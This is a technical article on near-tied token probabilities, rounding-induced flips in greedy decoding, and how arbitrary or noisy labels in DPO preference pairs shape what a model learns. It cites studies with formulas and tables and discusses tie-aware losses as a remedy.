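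Entropy has a different weakness. It barely distinguishes top-two probabilities of 0.41 and 0.39 from 0.50 and 0.30, because the unlikely tokens contribute more than half of the total in both cases. An exact tie between two tokens also has almost the same entropy as a distribution where one token has a probability of 0.90 and 43 others share the rest equally, and a threshold of 0.7 would exclude the tie but admit the other. A threshold of 0.3 would admit every position whose leading token has a probability of 0.90, since the entropy there is at least 0.33. These positions are uncertain, because sampling sometimes picks another token, but they are not near-ties.

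The best measure of a near-tie depends on the question. The difference in logits, divided by the temperature, determines how evenly sampling splits between two tokens. Their combined probability determines how often sampling picks either of them. For greedy decoding, the difference in logits matters most, because small errors in the computation can reverse the order of two tokens with close logits.

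### Why greedy decoding can flip too

A model computes each logit through many long sums, and the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions because computers store numbers with limited precision. For example, with three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

Developers often run language models in BF16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits than FP16 and far fewer than the 32-bit FP32. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. The logits of "so" and "and" in the example differ by only 0.05, so rounding could make them equal.

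Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state the exact condition for a flip. Let e₁ and e₂ be the changes in the two tokens' logits from one computation to another. The runner-up overtakes the leader when

$$e_2 - e_1 > s_1 - s_2$$

For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the measured change per logit between BF16 and FP16 was typically about 0.026, which suggests that the gap between two logits typically changes by about 0.037. That is close to the 0.05 gap between the logits of "so" and "and". The tokens with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.03 have logits 3.46 apart, more than 90 times the typical change in the gap.

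Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example from a real model in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one greedy run, the probabilities were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have". After the same text in another run, they were 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have". The implied difference in logits fell from 0.125 to almost zero. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step would explain the flip.

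The order of the additions can change for reasons unrelated to the prompt. Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation to how the graphics processor schedules parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the computation gives identical results whenever all its inputs are identical, where the inputs include the other requests the server is processing. A server handles several requests together as a batch, and the software chooses an order of addition to suit the batch size. Users do not control how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them.

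The evidence favours this second explanation, at least for ordinary inference on one processor. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the same sequences through a small Qwen model twice, one at a time, and the leading token never changed. When they ran the sequences in a batch of 32, it changed at 62 of 32,640 positions. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are true. With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

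### How often greedy outputs change

Flips are rare at any single token but common over a whole response. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared batched greedy decoding in BF16 with a fixed reference computation for five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. At positions where all preceding tokens matched, the two computations produced different tokens between 0.3% and 1.3% of the time. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems was 0.48%. If flips were independent, that rate would change half of all outputs within about 145 tokens.

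Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes long solutions before it answers. Its greedy outputs for more than 90% of a set of 500 mathematics problems differed between at least two settings in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the settings in BF16 and did not vary in FP32.

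Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared number formats over 32,640 positions. Changing the batch size produced 320 flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. Rounding errors were eight times as large in BF16 as in FP16, which matches the formats' difference in precision. Such counts are hard to compare between studies, though. For one small model, changing the batch size altered more than half of the gaps between the top two logits in sequences of 256 tokens, but none in sequences of 512.

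Most of these flips occur at near-ties. In an FP16 test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, all 62 flips happened where the top two logits differed by less than 0.05, although only 4.3% of positions were that close. In BF16, which has larger errors, they found flips at differences of 0.5 and more, so no single cut-off for a near-tie applies to every format. Chu and colleagues found that the new token was one of the top two in 94% to 99% of flips for four of their models. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the figure was only 70%, and in about a tenth of that model's flips the new token was not among the 50 most probable.

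Du and colleagues' results are also more mixed than near-ties alone would predict. TinyLlama gave different outputs in BF16 and FP16 for 59 of 100 school mathematics problems. In 30 of the 59, the top two logits were exactly equal where the outputs diverged, whereas the median difference was 5.9 in comparable cases without a flip. In the other 29, the difference was at least 0.001, and Du and colleagues attribute those flips to errors accumulated earlier in the computation. But 0.001 is a very strict limit. In the example of 0.41 against 0.39, the logits differ by about 0.05, which is fifty times that limit, so some of the 29 may well be near-ties by any ordinary standard.

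A flip between nearly tied tokens can change the result or only the wording. When Du and colleagues switched a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters from BF16 to FP16, 19 of 100 mathematics answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, though the number of correct answers only rose from 27 to 28. On a set of programming problems, the same model wrote identical text in both formats for only 26% of the problems, but for 98% of them both versions passed the tests or both failed.

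For preference pairs sampled at temperature 1, rounding adds little randomness, because sampling already picks near-tied tokens with almost equal probability. Rounding matters more for a judge model that decodes greedily, since the same response could receive a different score when the server is busier. The order of "know" and "have" flipped depending on the hardware or the batch, so a near-tied token's higher rank is hardly evidence that the model favours it.

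### How common near-ties are

Chu and colleagues designed a method that rechecks a token whenever the top two logits are closer than a chosen limit, so their tests also record how often the logits come that close when models answer mathematics problems with greedy decoding. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted near-ties in a very different setting, where a small model without instruction tuning predicts each next token of existing Wikipedia articles. A logit difference of 0.5 splits the probability between the two tokens 62 to 38, and a difference of 1 splits it 73 to 27.

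| Model | Text | Difference below 0.5 | Difference below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Its own maths answers | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Its own maths answers | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Its own maths answers | – | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Its own maths answers | – | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Wikipedia articles | 31.8% | 52.4% |

Model size probably does not explain the high figures in the last row. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested two models with 7 billion parameters and found them almost as uncertain about unfamiliar prose as a much smaller one. For pairs built from a model's own outputs, the mathematics figures are the better guide, because the model is then continuing its own text. But these figures come from greedy decoding, and sampled text may contain more near-ties, since each unlikely token can lead the model into less familiar text.

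Even at 4.1%, a 500-token answer contains about 20 positions where the top two tokens are no further apart than 62 to 38. Two answers sampled at temperature 1 will almost never match at all of these positions. Among the models answering mathematics problems, the reasoning model has the most near-ties. Yuan and colleagues also observed that the top two tokens are often very close in reasoning models.

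### Which tokens are uncertain

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured entropy rather than the difference between the top two tokens. Qwen3-8B, another reasoning model, answered competition mathematics problems at temperature 1, producing more than a million tokens. About half had an entropy below 0.01, so the model was practically certain of them. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672.

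That 20% is an upper limit on the share of positions where the top two probabilities differ by 0.2 or less. At such a position, the leading token has a probability of at most 0.6, so the entropy is at least 0.673 and the position belongs to the 20%. The 20% also includes an unknown number of positions that are uncertain but not nearly tied, because an entropy of 0.672 fits both a split of about 60 to 40 between two tokens and the distribution in the earlier table whose leading token has a probability of 0.90.

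Wang and colleagues then ranked frequently used tokens by their average entropy. Words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "however", "because", "thus" and "wait", had high averages, as did words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose" and "assume". The tokens with the lowest averages were mostly word endings, fragments of program code and parts of mathematical expressions. The start of a long word or formula often has only one sensible continuation.

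These are averages for each token, and the same token can be certain in one place and uncertain in another. Du and colleagues, for example, found digits eight times overrepresented among the tokens that flipped between BF16 and FP16, but parts of mathematical expressions rank among the most certain tokens in Wang and colleagues' data. The contrast may be due to the large difference in ability between the models. TinyLlama, the main model in Du and colleagues' study, solved about 2% of the school mathematics problems in one of their tests, and a model that cannot do the arithmetic has little basis for choosing between digits.

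Wang and colleagues call high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because they often begin different lines of reasoning. To test this, they changed the temperature separately for tokens above and below an entropy threshold of 0.672. Lowering it only for high-entropy tokens reduced the model's scores on competition problems much more than lowering it only for low-entropy tokens. Raising it for low-entropy tokens could produce nonsense, while raising it for high-entropy tokens did much less harm. So at least some high-entropy tokens affect the solution and not only its wording. The experiment cannot show how many do, because it treats all tokens above the threshold alike.

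Uncertain tokens also seem to stay in mostly the same positions after further training. When Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning, the positions in the top 20% by entropy still overlapped by about 87% with those of the original model. A token can also matter a great deal when the model is confident in it. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) studies tokens that trigger failures in mathematical reasoning and distinguishes uncertain ones from those that the model chooses with an average probability of 99.9%.

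## When does a near-tied token make the label on a pair wrong or arbitrary?

When two tokens are nearly tied, which responses enter the data depends on chance, but the label is no less accurate. A program that checks answers to the pens question will mark £8 as right and £12 as wrong regardless of how the responses were sampled.

A near-tied token makes the label misleading only when another condition also holds. The two continuations may be equally good, so the scorer's errors determine which one wins. They may differ in quality, but with only one response sampled from each token, the response with the worse token can win by luck. Or the label may be right about the two responses, but DPO applies it to hundreds of tokens unrelated to the difference between them.

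### Equally good responses and scorer error

Suppose the scorer's number for each response is its true quality plus an error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. If one response is better by d, the scorer ranks the pair the wrong way round with probability

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The √2 is there because both scores contain an error. Developers often keep only pairs whose scores differ by some minimum, so the table also shows the effect of requiring a gap of 2s.

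| Difference in quality | Wrong labels, all pairs | Pairs that pass the minimum gap | Wrong labels among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16% | 50% |
| 0.5s | 36% | 18% | 21% |
| 1s | 24% | 26% | 7% |
| 2s | 8% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 3s | 2% | 76% | under 0.1% |

In the top row, the two responses are equally good, so neither label is wrong and 50% means the label is random. The minimum gap helps a good deal when there is a small real difference, but in the top row it discards 84% of the pairs and leaves the labels on the remaining 16% as arbitrary as before. Pairs that first differ at "4" and "four" and then continue equally well belong in the top row. Since DPO cannot record a tie, developers have to drop such a pair or accept an arbitrary label.

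Reward models give different scores to equally good answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers. The reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.7 to Barbora Strýcová and −8.2 to Hsieh Su-wei, although both won the women's doubles. It gave −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, and −18.8 to Jack Sock, who won nothing that year. Even when differences of up to 3 counted as ties, Skywork's scores tied for only 4 of the 16 pairs of equally good answers. ArmoRM's scores, which both Xiao and colleagues and Huang and Goyal used in their experiments, tied for 3 of the 16, with a tolerance suited to their smaller scale.

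One example can't show how common this is, but Viswanathan and colleagues also prove that a reward model can always score better responses above worse ones and still give different scores to equally good responses. In their simplest model, quality comes in whole steps, and scoring errors are spread evenly between half a step too low and half a step too high. Two equally good responses then almost never get the same score. Treating gaps of less than half a step as ties would catch 75% of the equally good pairs, but would also count 12.5% of the pairs one step apart as ties. Benchmarks that always contain a better and a worse response mostly don't detect this weakness.

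A reward model also repeats these errors. If it scores "4" above "four", it will do so every time it sees the same two texts. Viswanathan and colleagues stress that the errors can correlate with features such as style, which a policy can learn. The labels then favor the same feature across many pairs without reflecting quality. Training the reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores is a partial remedy. *reWordBench* (2025) found that this also made reward models more robust to other changes in the text.

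When a judge model compares two responses side by side, their order can also cause errors. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) presented 1,120 pairs in both orders. The verdicts were inconsistent for 25.3% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 76.2% with Llama 3 8B.

Random error can hardly explain the last figure. As *Who Judges Matters* (2026) shows, a judge that picks its preferred response with probability p on each reading contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never above 50%. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first response with probability q contradicts itself with probability

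$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which is never below 50%. A rate of 76.2% would follow if the judge picked the same position 86% of the time. *Who Judges Matters* estimates that a Gemma judge followed the first position in about 88% of its choices.

Stronger judges are less affected by the order of the responses. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), reversing the order changed 32% of a small Qwen model's verdicts and between 11.7% and 14.7% of those from MiniMax models. Asking the same judge again in the same order helps little, because *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges can repeat their verdicts almost perfectly and still have a severe position bias. Randomising the order stops the bias from favouring one source of responses, but when two responses are equally good, the label is still arbitrary because it depends on which response was randomly placed first.

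These figures are for pairs in general, not specifically for pairs that diverge at a near-tied token. There is better evidence that small differences in quality are hard to learn. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compared learning from the original scores with learning from evenly spaced scores in the same order. Even spacing substantially improved accuracy, most of all for pairs whose original scores were closest.

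### One sampled response per token

Now suppose the scorer makes no mistakes, and the two tokens really do differ in value. Let u be the success probability after the better token, meaning the share of complete continuations from that point that reach a correct answer, and let v be the same for the worse token. The developers sample one continuation from each and check both answers:

| Better token's continuation | Worse token's continuation | Probability | Result |
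|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | u(1 − v) | Pair favours the better token |
| Wrong | Right | v(1 − u) | Pair favours the worse token |
| Right | Right | uv | No pair |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − u)(1 − v) | No pair |

Among the pairs that have one right and one wrong answer, the share that favours the worse token is therefore

$$\frac{v(1-u)}{u(1-v)+v(1-u)}$$

With success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the share is 0.20 / 0.50, or 40%. With 0.6 and 0.1, it is 0.04 / 0.58, or about 7%. If a wrong token makes a correct answer impossible, v is zero and so is the share. The share depends on the values of u and v, not only on the difference between them. A difference of five percentage points gives 45% when the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.50, but 32% when they are 0.95 and 0.90.

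In all these cases the label ranks the two responses correctly, because the chosen one has the correct answer, but it is misleading about the tokens where they diverge. In the pens example, one response might continue with "four", set up the sum correctly, then multiply 4 by 2 and get 6, while another writes "4" and gets the right answer. Training on that pair then pushes the policy toward writing digits.

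An answer can easily start with the right token and still be wrong. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports an experiment on questions that models had answered wrongly. Altering the models' computation at the first step of the answer led them to produce the right first token in 82.7% to 92.5% of cases, but a fully correct answer in only 30.5% to 38.0%.

Sampling more continuations from each token reduces the effect of luck, but slowly. Suppose two tokens lead to a correct answer with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and the token with more correct answers wins. Excluding ties in the number of correct answers, the worse token wins 40% of comparisons with one continuation each and 38% with two. *Cliff Tokens* estimates success probabilities from 64 continuations at each position. With 64 from each token, the worse one would still win about 11% of the time.

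Kim and No (2026) encountered the same problem in reinforcement learning, in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*. They trained a small Qwen model on eight attempts at each school mathematics problem. The trained model solved 95.4% of problems at least once in eight tries when the training attempts used eight different first tokens once each, and 96.1% when they used four first tokens twice each. Kim and No suggest that a single unlucky attempt can make a good first token look bad. It can, but a second attempt helps so little in the calculation above that this may not explain much of the improvement.

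### One label for every token

A pair with an accurate label, where the better token is in the chosen response, can also mislead, because DPO applies the label to every token after the split, not only the one that made the difference. In Huang and Goyal's data, two responses sampled from the same Llama model differed by more than 400 token edits on average. If one near-tied token determined which response succeeded and which failed, the label also applies to hundreds of other tokens.

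Kim and No describe the same effect in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to one prompt and gives every token in a response the same credit. During training, the most probable first token became even more probable, although it had little to do with whether the answer was right. When they removed the first token from the loss, the share of problems solved in one attempt barely changed, from 84.5% to 84.6%, so the misplaced credit on that token apparently did no harm. But they tested only one token, and a long pair has hundreds.

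Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, try to connect variation among tokens with noise in the data. They give every token its own reward and define the quality of a response as the average reward of its tokens, S_w for the chosen response and S_l for the rejected one. Their theorem limits the probability that the chosen response is no better than the rejected one. If every token's reward lies within a range of width c, and the responses have n_w and n_l tokens, it reduces to

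$$P(S_w \le S_l) \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{2\,\big(\mathbb{E}[S_w]-\mathbb{E}[S_l]\big)^2}{c^2\,(1/n_w + 1/n_l)}\right)$$

The limit is 37% for two responses of 100 tokens, with rewards between 0 and 1 and an expected difference of 0.1. It falls to 2% if the expected difference is 0.2, and rises to 78% if the difference stays at 0.1 and the range of rewards doubles.

Liu and colleagues' theorem gives only an upper limit on noise, so it does not quite establish their conclusion that greater variation in token rewards makes noise more likely. A wider range of rewards permits more noise but does not prove that there is any. The proof also uses McDiarmid's inequality, which requires the token rewards to be independent, though Liu and colleagues do not state this assumption in the theorem. Token rewards in text are usually not independent. For example, after "six groups of two", most of the following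 tokens help to build the wrong answer. Just after the theorem, Liu and colleagues also write that a greater difference in average rewards means more noise, but according to the formula and the appendix it means less noise. The theorem does not include next-token probabilities, so it gives no prediction about near-ties.

*TIS-DPO* provides better evidence that how credit is distributed across tokens matters. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on safety data, and a safety classifier approved 96.7% of responses when they weighted each token by its estimated importance, 74.9% when they weighted all tokens equally, and 21% when they used random weights. They estimated the weights with two further models trained on the same pairs, so those models may also have contributed to the improvement.

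### Near-ties with reliable labels

None of these problems arises when the near-tied token settles the outcome and the scorer checks the outcome exactly. Suppose a user asks for the current temperature in Oslo, and the model has to call either "current_weather" (probability 0.49) or "weather_forecast" (probability 0.47). The scorer is a program that accepts only "current_weather". Later tokens in the call cannot correct the wrong choice, so a call to "weather_forecast" always fails, and in every pair with one success and one failure the preferred response calls the right function. The call is also short, so few other tokens can receive credit.

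The near-tie helps here, because two samples contain one call to each function 46% of the time, so developers need fewer samples to collect informative pairs. If the right function had a probability of 0.95 and the wrong one 0.03, only about 6% of sample pairs would contain both. Some pairs for tool calls come from a scorer that checks for specific errors in the call.

The check has to match the task, though. If either function would have given the user the temperature but the program accepts only one, the label is arbitrary, however exact the program is.

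### Does a token's probability reflect its quality?

Neither the formula for scorer error nor the formula for luck includes the two tokens' probabilities. Those probabilities determine how often two samples diverge at a given position, but not how often the resulting label is misleading. Near-ties would produce worse labels than other positions only if tokens with similar probabilities also tended to be similar in quality.

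Kim and No tested how the probability of a response's first token relates to the response's quality. In mathematics, this token is usually a word such as "First", "Let" or "To". They forced the model to start with each of its 20 most probable first tokens in turn, let it finish normally, and checked the answers. The table shows five of their nine combinations of model and problem set. The last column gives the result of applying the formula for u and v to the average success rates, as if every problem were equally hard.

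| Model and problems | Most probable token ÷ 20th | Correct after most probable | Correct after 20th | Pairs that would favour the 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, BigMath-Easy | 1,100 | 43.1% | 37.0% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 51,000 | 87.7% | 85.4% | 45% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, GSM8K | 260,000 | 96.4% | 90.1% | 25% |
| Gemma 4 31B, GSM8K | 3.1 million | 96.66% | 96.63% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, GSM8K | 14 million | 92.5% | 90.3% | 43% |

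Across all nine, the most probable first token was between about a thousand and ten million times as probable as the 20th, but the success rates differed by at most 6.3 percentage points. So a label on two responses that start differently can be close to arbitrary even where the model was practically certain how to start. Kim and No also compared the meaning of the responses after removing the first token. They found that different first tokens led to different kinds of solution, so the responses were not near-copies.

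These models are all post-trained. For the base version of Gemma 4 31B, success fell from 70.0% after the most probable first token to 55.3% after the 20th most probable.

The first few tokens of a response can largely determine whether a base model solves a problem. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made the base model Olmo 3 7B start every response with the same two tokens, a full stop with two line breaks and then "Okay". The share of competition problems it solved rose from 42% to 78%. With "Okay" alone as the opening, it solved 74.9%, although "Okay" was on average only the 542nd most probable first token. They traced the effect to training data in which "Okay" opens most of the worked reasoning examples. The effect also depended on position. The model solved 69% to 71% of problems with "Okay" inserted at the start of the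 first or second paragraph, 38% without it, and 23% to 30% with it in one of the next four paragraphs.

In both studies, therefore, an opening's probability was a poor guide to its quality. Post-trained models gave high probability to some openings that were hardly better than the rest, while a base model gave little probability to one that was much better. The result for post-trained models may be more relevant here, since developers usually build DPO pairs from models after supervised fine-tuning. However, neither study compares two nearly tied tokens, and an opening such as "Let" has much less content than a number or a function name in the middle of a response.

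### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to measure how often labels are wrong at different top-two gaps. The closest work sorts pairs by the gap between the scores of whole responses. *PLC-DPO* (2026) proposes a variant of DPO that estimates the probability that each pair's label is correct, that it is reversed, or that the pair is really a tie. On held-out pairs, the estimated probability of a tie was higher in the fifth with the smallest score gaps than in the fifth with the largest. On a separate dataset with several human annotators per pair, the estimate averaged 0.081 where the annotators were unanimous, 0.090 where they disagreed and 0.100 where most of them called a tie. It rose across these groups as expected, but only slightly.

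How close two tokens are in probability doesn't determine how close the resulting answers are in score. The answers £8 and £12 can diverge at a near-tie and receive very different scores, while two answers that diverge at a token the model rarely samples can be equally good. A direct test would take positions with different gaps between the top two tokens, sample many continuations from each token, and compare the estimated success probabilities with the labels that single pairs would have received. This would take a lot of compute, because identifying the better of two tokens with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 correctly 95% of the time would require about 125 rollouts from each token at every position tested.

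## What does the model learn from a pair with an arbitrary label?

A single arbitrary label changes the policy as much as an accurate one, because the DPO loss uses only the two responses and their order. Over many pairs, arbitrary labels largely cancel out if they favour each side equally often, but if they lean slightly to one side, they can turn a near-tie into a near-certainty.

### One update on one pair

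Training moves the model's parameters against the gradient of the loss. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, write the gradient for one pair as a sum over tokens:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x, y_{l,<t})\right]$$

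An update raises the log-probability of every chosen token and lowers that of every rejected token. The factor σ(−m), where m is the margin, is the probability of the opposite label under the policy's implied rewards. It is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.12 once the margin reaches 2, and 0.88 if the margin is −2. The formula does not depend on whether the label is right.

Suppose the chosen response is "Twelve pens make 4 groups of three, so they cost £8" and the rejected one is the same except that it has "four" instead of "4". The shared opening, "Twelve pens make", cancels here, as it does in the loss.

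At the next position, the two sums contain the log-probabilities of different tokens under the same distribution. The derivative of log p("4") with respect to the logit of token v is 1 − p(v) if v is "4", and −p(v) otherwise. Subtracting the corresponding derivative for "four" cancels the p(v) terms and leaves +1 for "4", −1 for "four" and 0 for all other tokens. The update therefore pushes the two logits in opposite directions by equal amounts, whether they were close together or far apart.

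The resulting change in probability does depend on how close they were. If the logit of a rises by a small amount δ and that of b falls by δ, then

$$\Delta p_a \approx \delta\,p_a(1-p_a+p_b), \qquad \Delta p_b \approx -\delta\,p_b(1+p_a-p_b)$$

With probabilities of 0.41 and 0.39, the chosen token gains about 0.40δ. With 0.95 and 0.03, it gains about 0.08δ. The same label therefore changes what the policy samples about five times as much at the near-tie. Almost all of the gain comes from the rejected token, because the other tokens lose or gain only in proportion to the gap between p_a and p_b. (This treats the logits as free to move separately. In a real model, the same parameters produce the logits at every position, so an update at one position also affects others.)

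After the responses split, the gradients from identical words no longer cancel exactly. "Groups" follows "4" in one response and "four" in the other, and the update makes it more probable in the first context and less probable in the second. Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, argue that such opposing updates to the same token make DPO less effective. They also point out that when the two contexts are similar, the gradients are nearly equal and almost cancel. But near-perfect cancellation would make the shared words harmless. They would do harm only if the leftover differences added up to something substantial over a long response, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tracked these gradients during training.

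### Many labels on the same choice

Suppose the two responses differ only in one token, a or b, and a scorer labels the pair many times, favouring a in a fraction q of cases. The average loss is

$$-q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$$

Its derivative with respect to m is σ(m) − q, so the loss is lowest where σ(m) = q, or m = log(q/(1 − q)). If nothing after the token matters, the margin is β times the change in the log-odds of a against b. The optimum is therefore

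$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_\theta(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Chen and colleagues use the same relation for whole responses. Dividing by β can turn a slight lean in the labels into a very large one in the trained model. The table shows token a's final share of the combined probability of a and b when the reference model splits them 50:50.

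| Labels favouring a | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

All three values of β are in use. Saini and colleagues, for example, trained with 0.01. Developers choose a small β to allow a large shift toward the better answer, but when the two answers are equally good, that shift only amplifies a quirk of the scorer.

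Random labels don't guarantee an even split either. If a fair coin labels a tied pair ten times, the result is 5:5 only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, one side gets at least six labels, and with β = 0.1 the optimum is 98:2 or more extreme.

Preference datasets seldom contain the same pair ten times, but many of their prompts may involve the same choice, such as whether to write a number in digits or words. Because the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, labels on different prompts can act like repeated labels on one pair. If a reward model scores digits slightly higher, its labels would then lean consistently toward digits.

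If a pair has only one label and nothing else in the data opposes it, q is 1 and there is no finite optimum. This happens with best-against-worst pairs from a scorer whose scores never change. The updates weaken as σ(−m) shrinks but never reach zero, so the number of passes through the data and the learning rate determine how far an arbitrary label moves the policy. The whole response can contribute to the margin, so the probability of the token where the two responses split may change much less than it would if that token alone produced the margin.

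### Training on tied pairs

Chen and colleagues tested DPO on pairs of responses that were almost equal in quality. They used the translation pairs described earlier and pairs of summaries, and for each summarization prompt they counted the pair with the smallest implicit margin as a tie. They trained one set of models on only the clear pairs and another on both clear and tied pairs.

Adding tied pairs made plain DPO worse. The best translation and summarisation models were all trained only on clear pairs, and the models trained with ties scored lower at nearly every distance from the reference model. The ties also kept the policy closer to the reference model. The formula for the optimum predicts this, because a pair whose labels would split 50:50 has an optimal margin of zero. During training, the margins on the tied translation pairs barely grew.

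Leaving ties out has a less obvious drawback. Chen and colleagues measured the implicit margins on new translation pairs after training with β = 0.1. Each entry gives their mean and standard deviation.

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper loss, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
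| Davidson loss, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

The first model never trained on a tied pair. Its margins on tied pairs average close to zero, but individual margins are often very large in either direction, even though the two translations are equally good. Discarding ties therefore avoids arbitrary labels, but the policy can still strongly favour one of two equally good responses.

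The last two rows come from losses that allow a tie as a third outcome. The Rao-Kupper model, which statisticians proposed in 1967, requires a response to win by more than a threshold α:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(m-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1-\sigma(m-\alpha)-\sigma(-m-\alpha)$$

Chen and colleagues set α to log 3, which gives two equal responses a 50% chance of a tie. The 1970 Davidson model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. For a pair labelled as a tie, both losses push the margin towards zero and stop when it reaches zero.

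With these losses, adding tied pairs no longer lowered performance. The models did about as well as those trained with DPO on clear pairs only, and they stayed closer to the reference model. In the published version of the paper, Chen and colleagues also report improvements over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning.

*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the Rao-Kupper form with α = 0.5, which gives equal responses about a 24% chance of a tie. It also includes an example of an arbitrary label in a standard dataset. GPT-4 gave two answers about the ballet dancer Ninette de Valois the same score of 8.5, but a common version of UltraFeedback marks one as preferred. The answers differ only in order and format.

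Guo and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on sets of 20,000 pairs, of which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties. They report that TODO consistently predicted preferences more accurately than DPO on new pairs from the same source and on a separate benchmark. But TODO also outperformed DPO on data without ties, so its advantage can't come only from handling tied pairs. The threshold α also changes the loss on clear pairs by requiring a larger margin.

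DPO still updates the policy when two equally good responses have a margin of zero, which is one objection to the method. Each such pair produces an update with a weight of 0.5. Over many pairs with balanced labels, these updates average to zero, but they still add noise to training.

### Ties as a remedy

Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) argue in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* that balanced labels on tied pairs can also be useful. DPO tends to reinforce features that merely accompany quality, such as length. They prove that a policy trained with DPO gives weight to such features even with unlimited data and no wrong labels, in a simplified model where the policy scores each response by adding up weighted features.

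Their remedy is to add pairs of equally good responses and either choose each label at random or include both labels. With both, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)$$

which is lowest at m = 0. Its gradient is the one the Rao-Kupper loss for ties would have with α = 0, so a developer can get much the same effect from ordinary DPO by entering a tied pair twice.

Equally good responses differ only in irrelevant features, so the policy can reduce the margin between them only by relying less on those features. Suppose the policy favours the longer of two equally good answers by a margin of 2. A label for the longer answer strengthens that preference with a gradient weight of 0.12, and a label for the shorter one weakens it with a weight of 0.88, so labels split evenly between the two reduce the preference on average.

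Thornley and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to recommend hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details, such as the street number and the size of the lobby, correlated almost perfectly with quality during training. They then tested the model with that correlation intact, removed and reversed.

| Training data | Correlation intact | Removed | Reversed |
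|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| 30% ties with similar irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| 30% ties with very different irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

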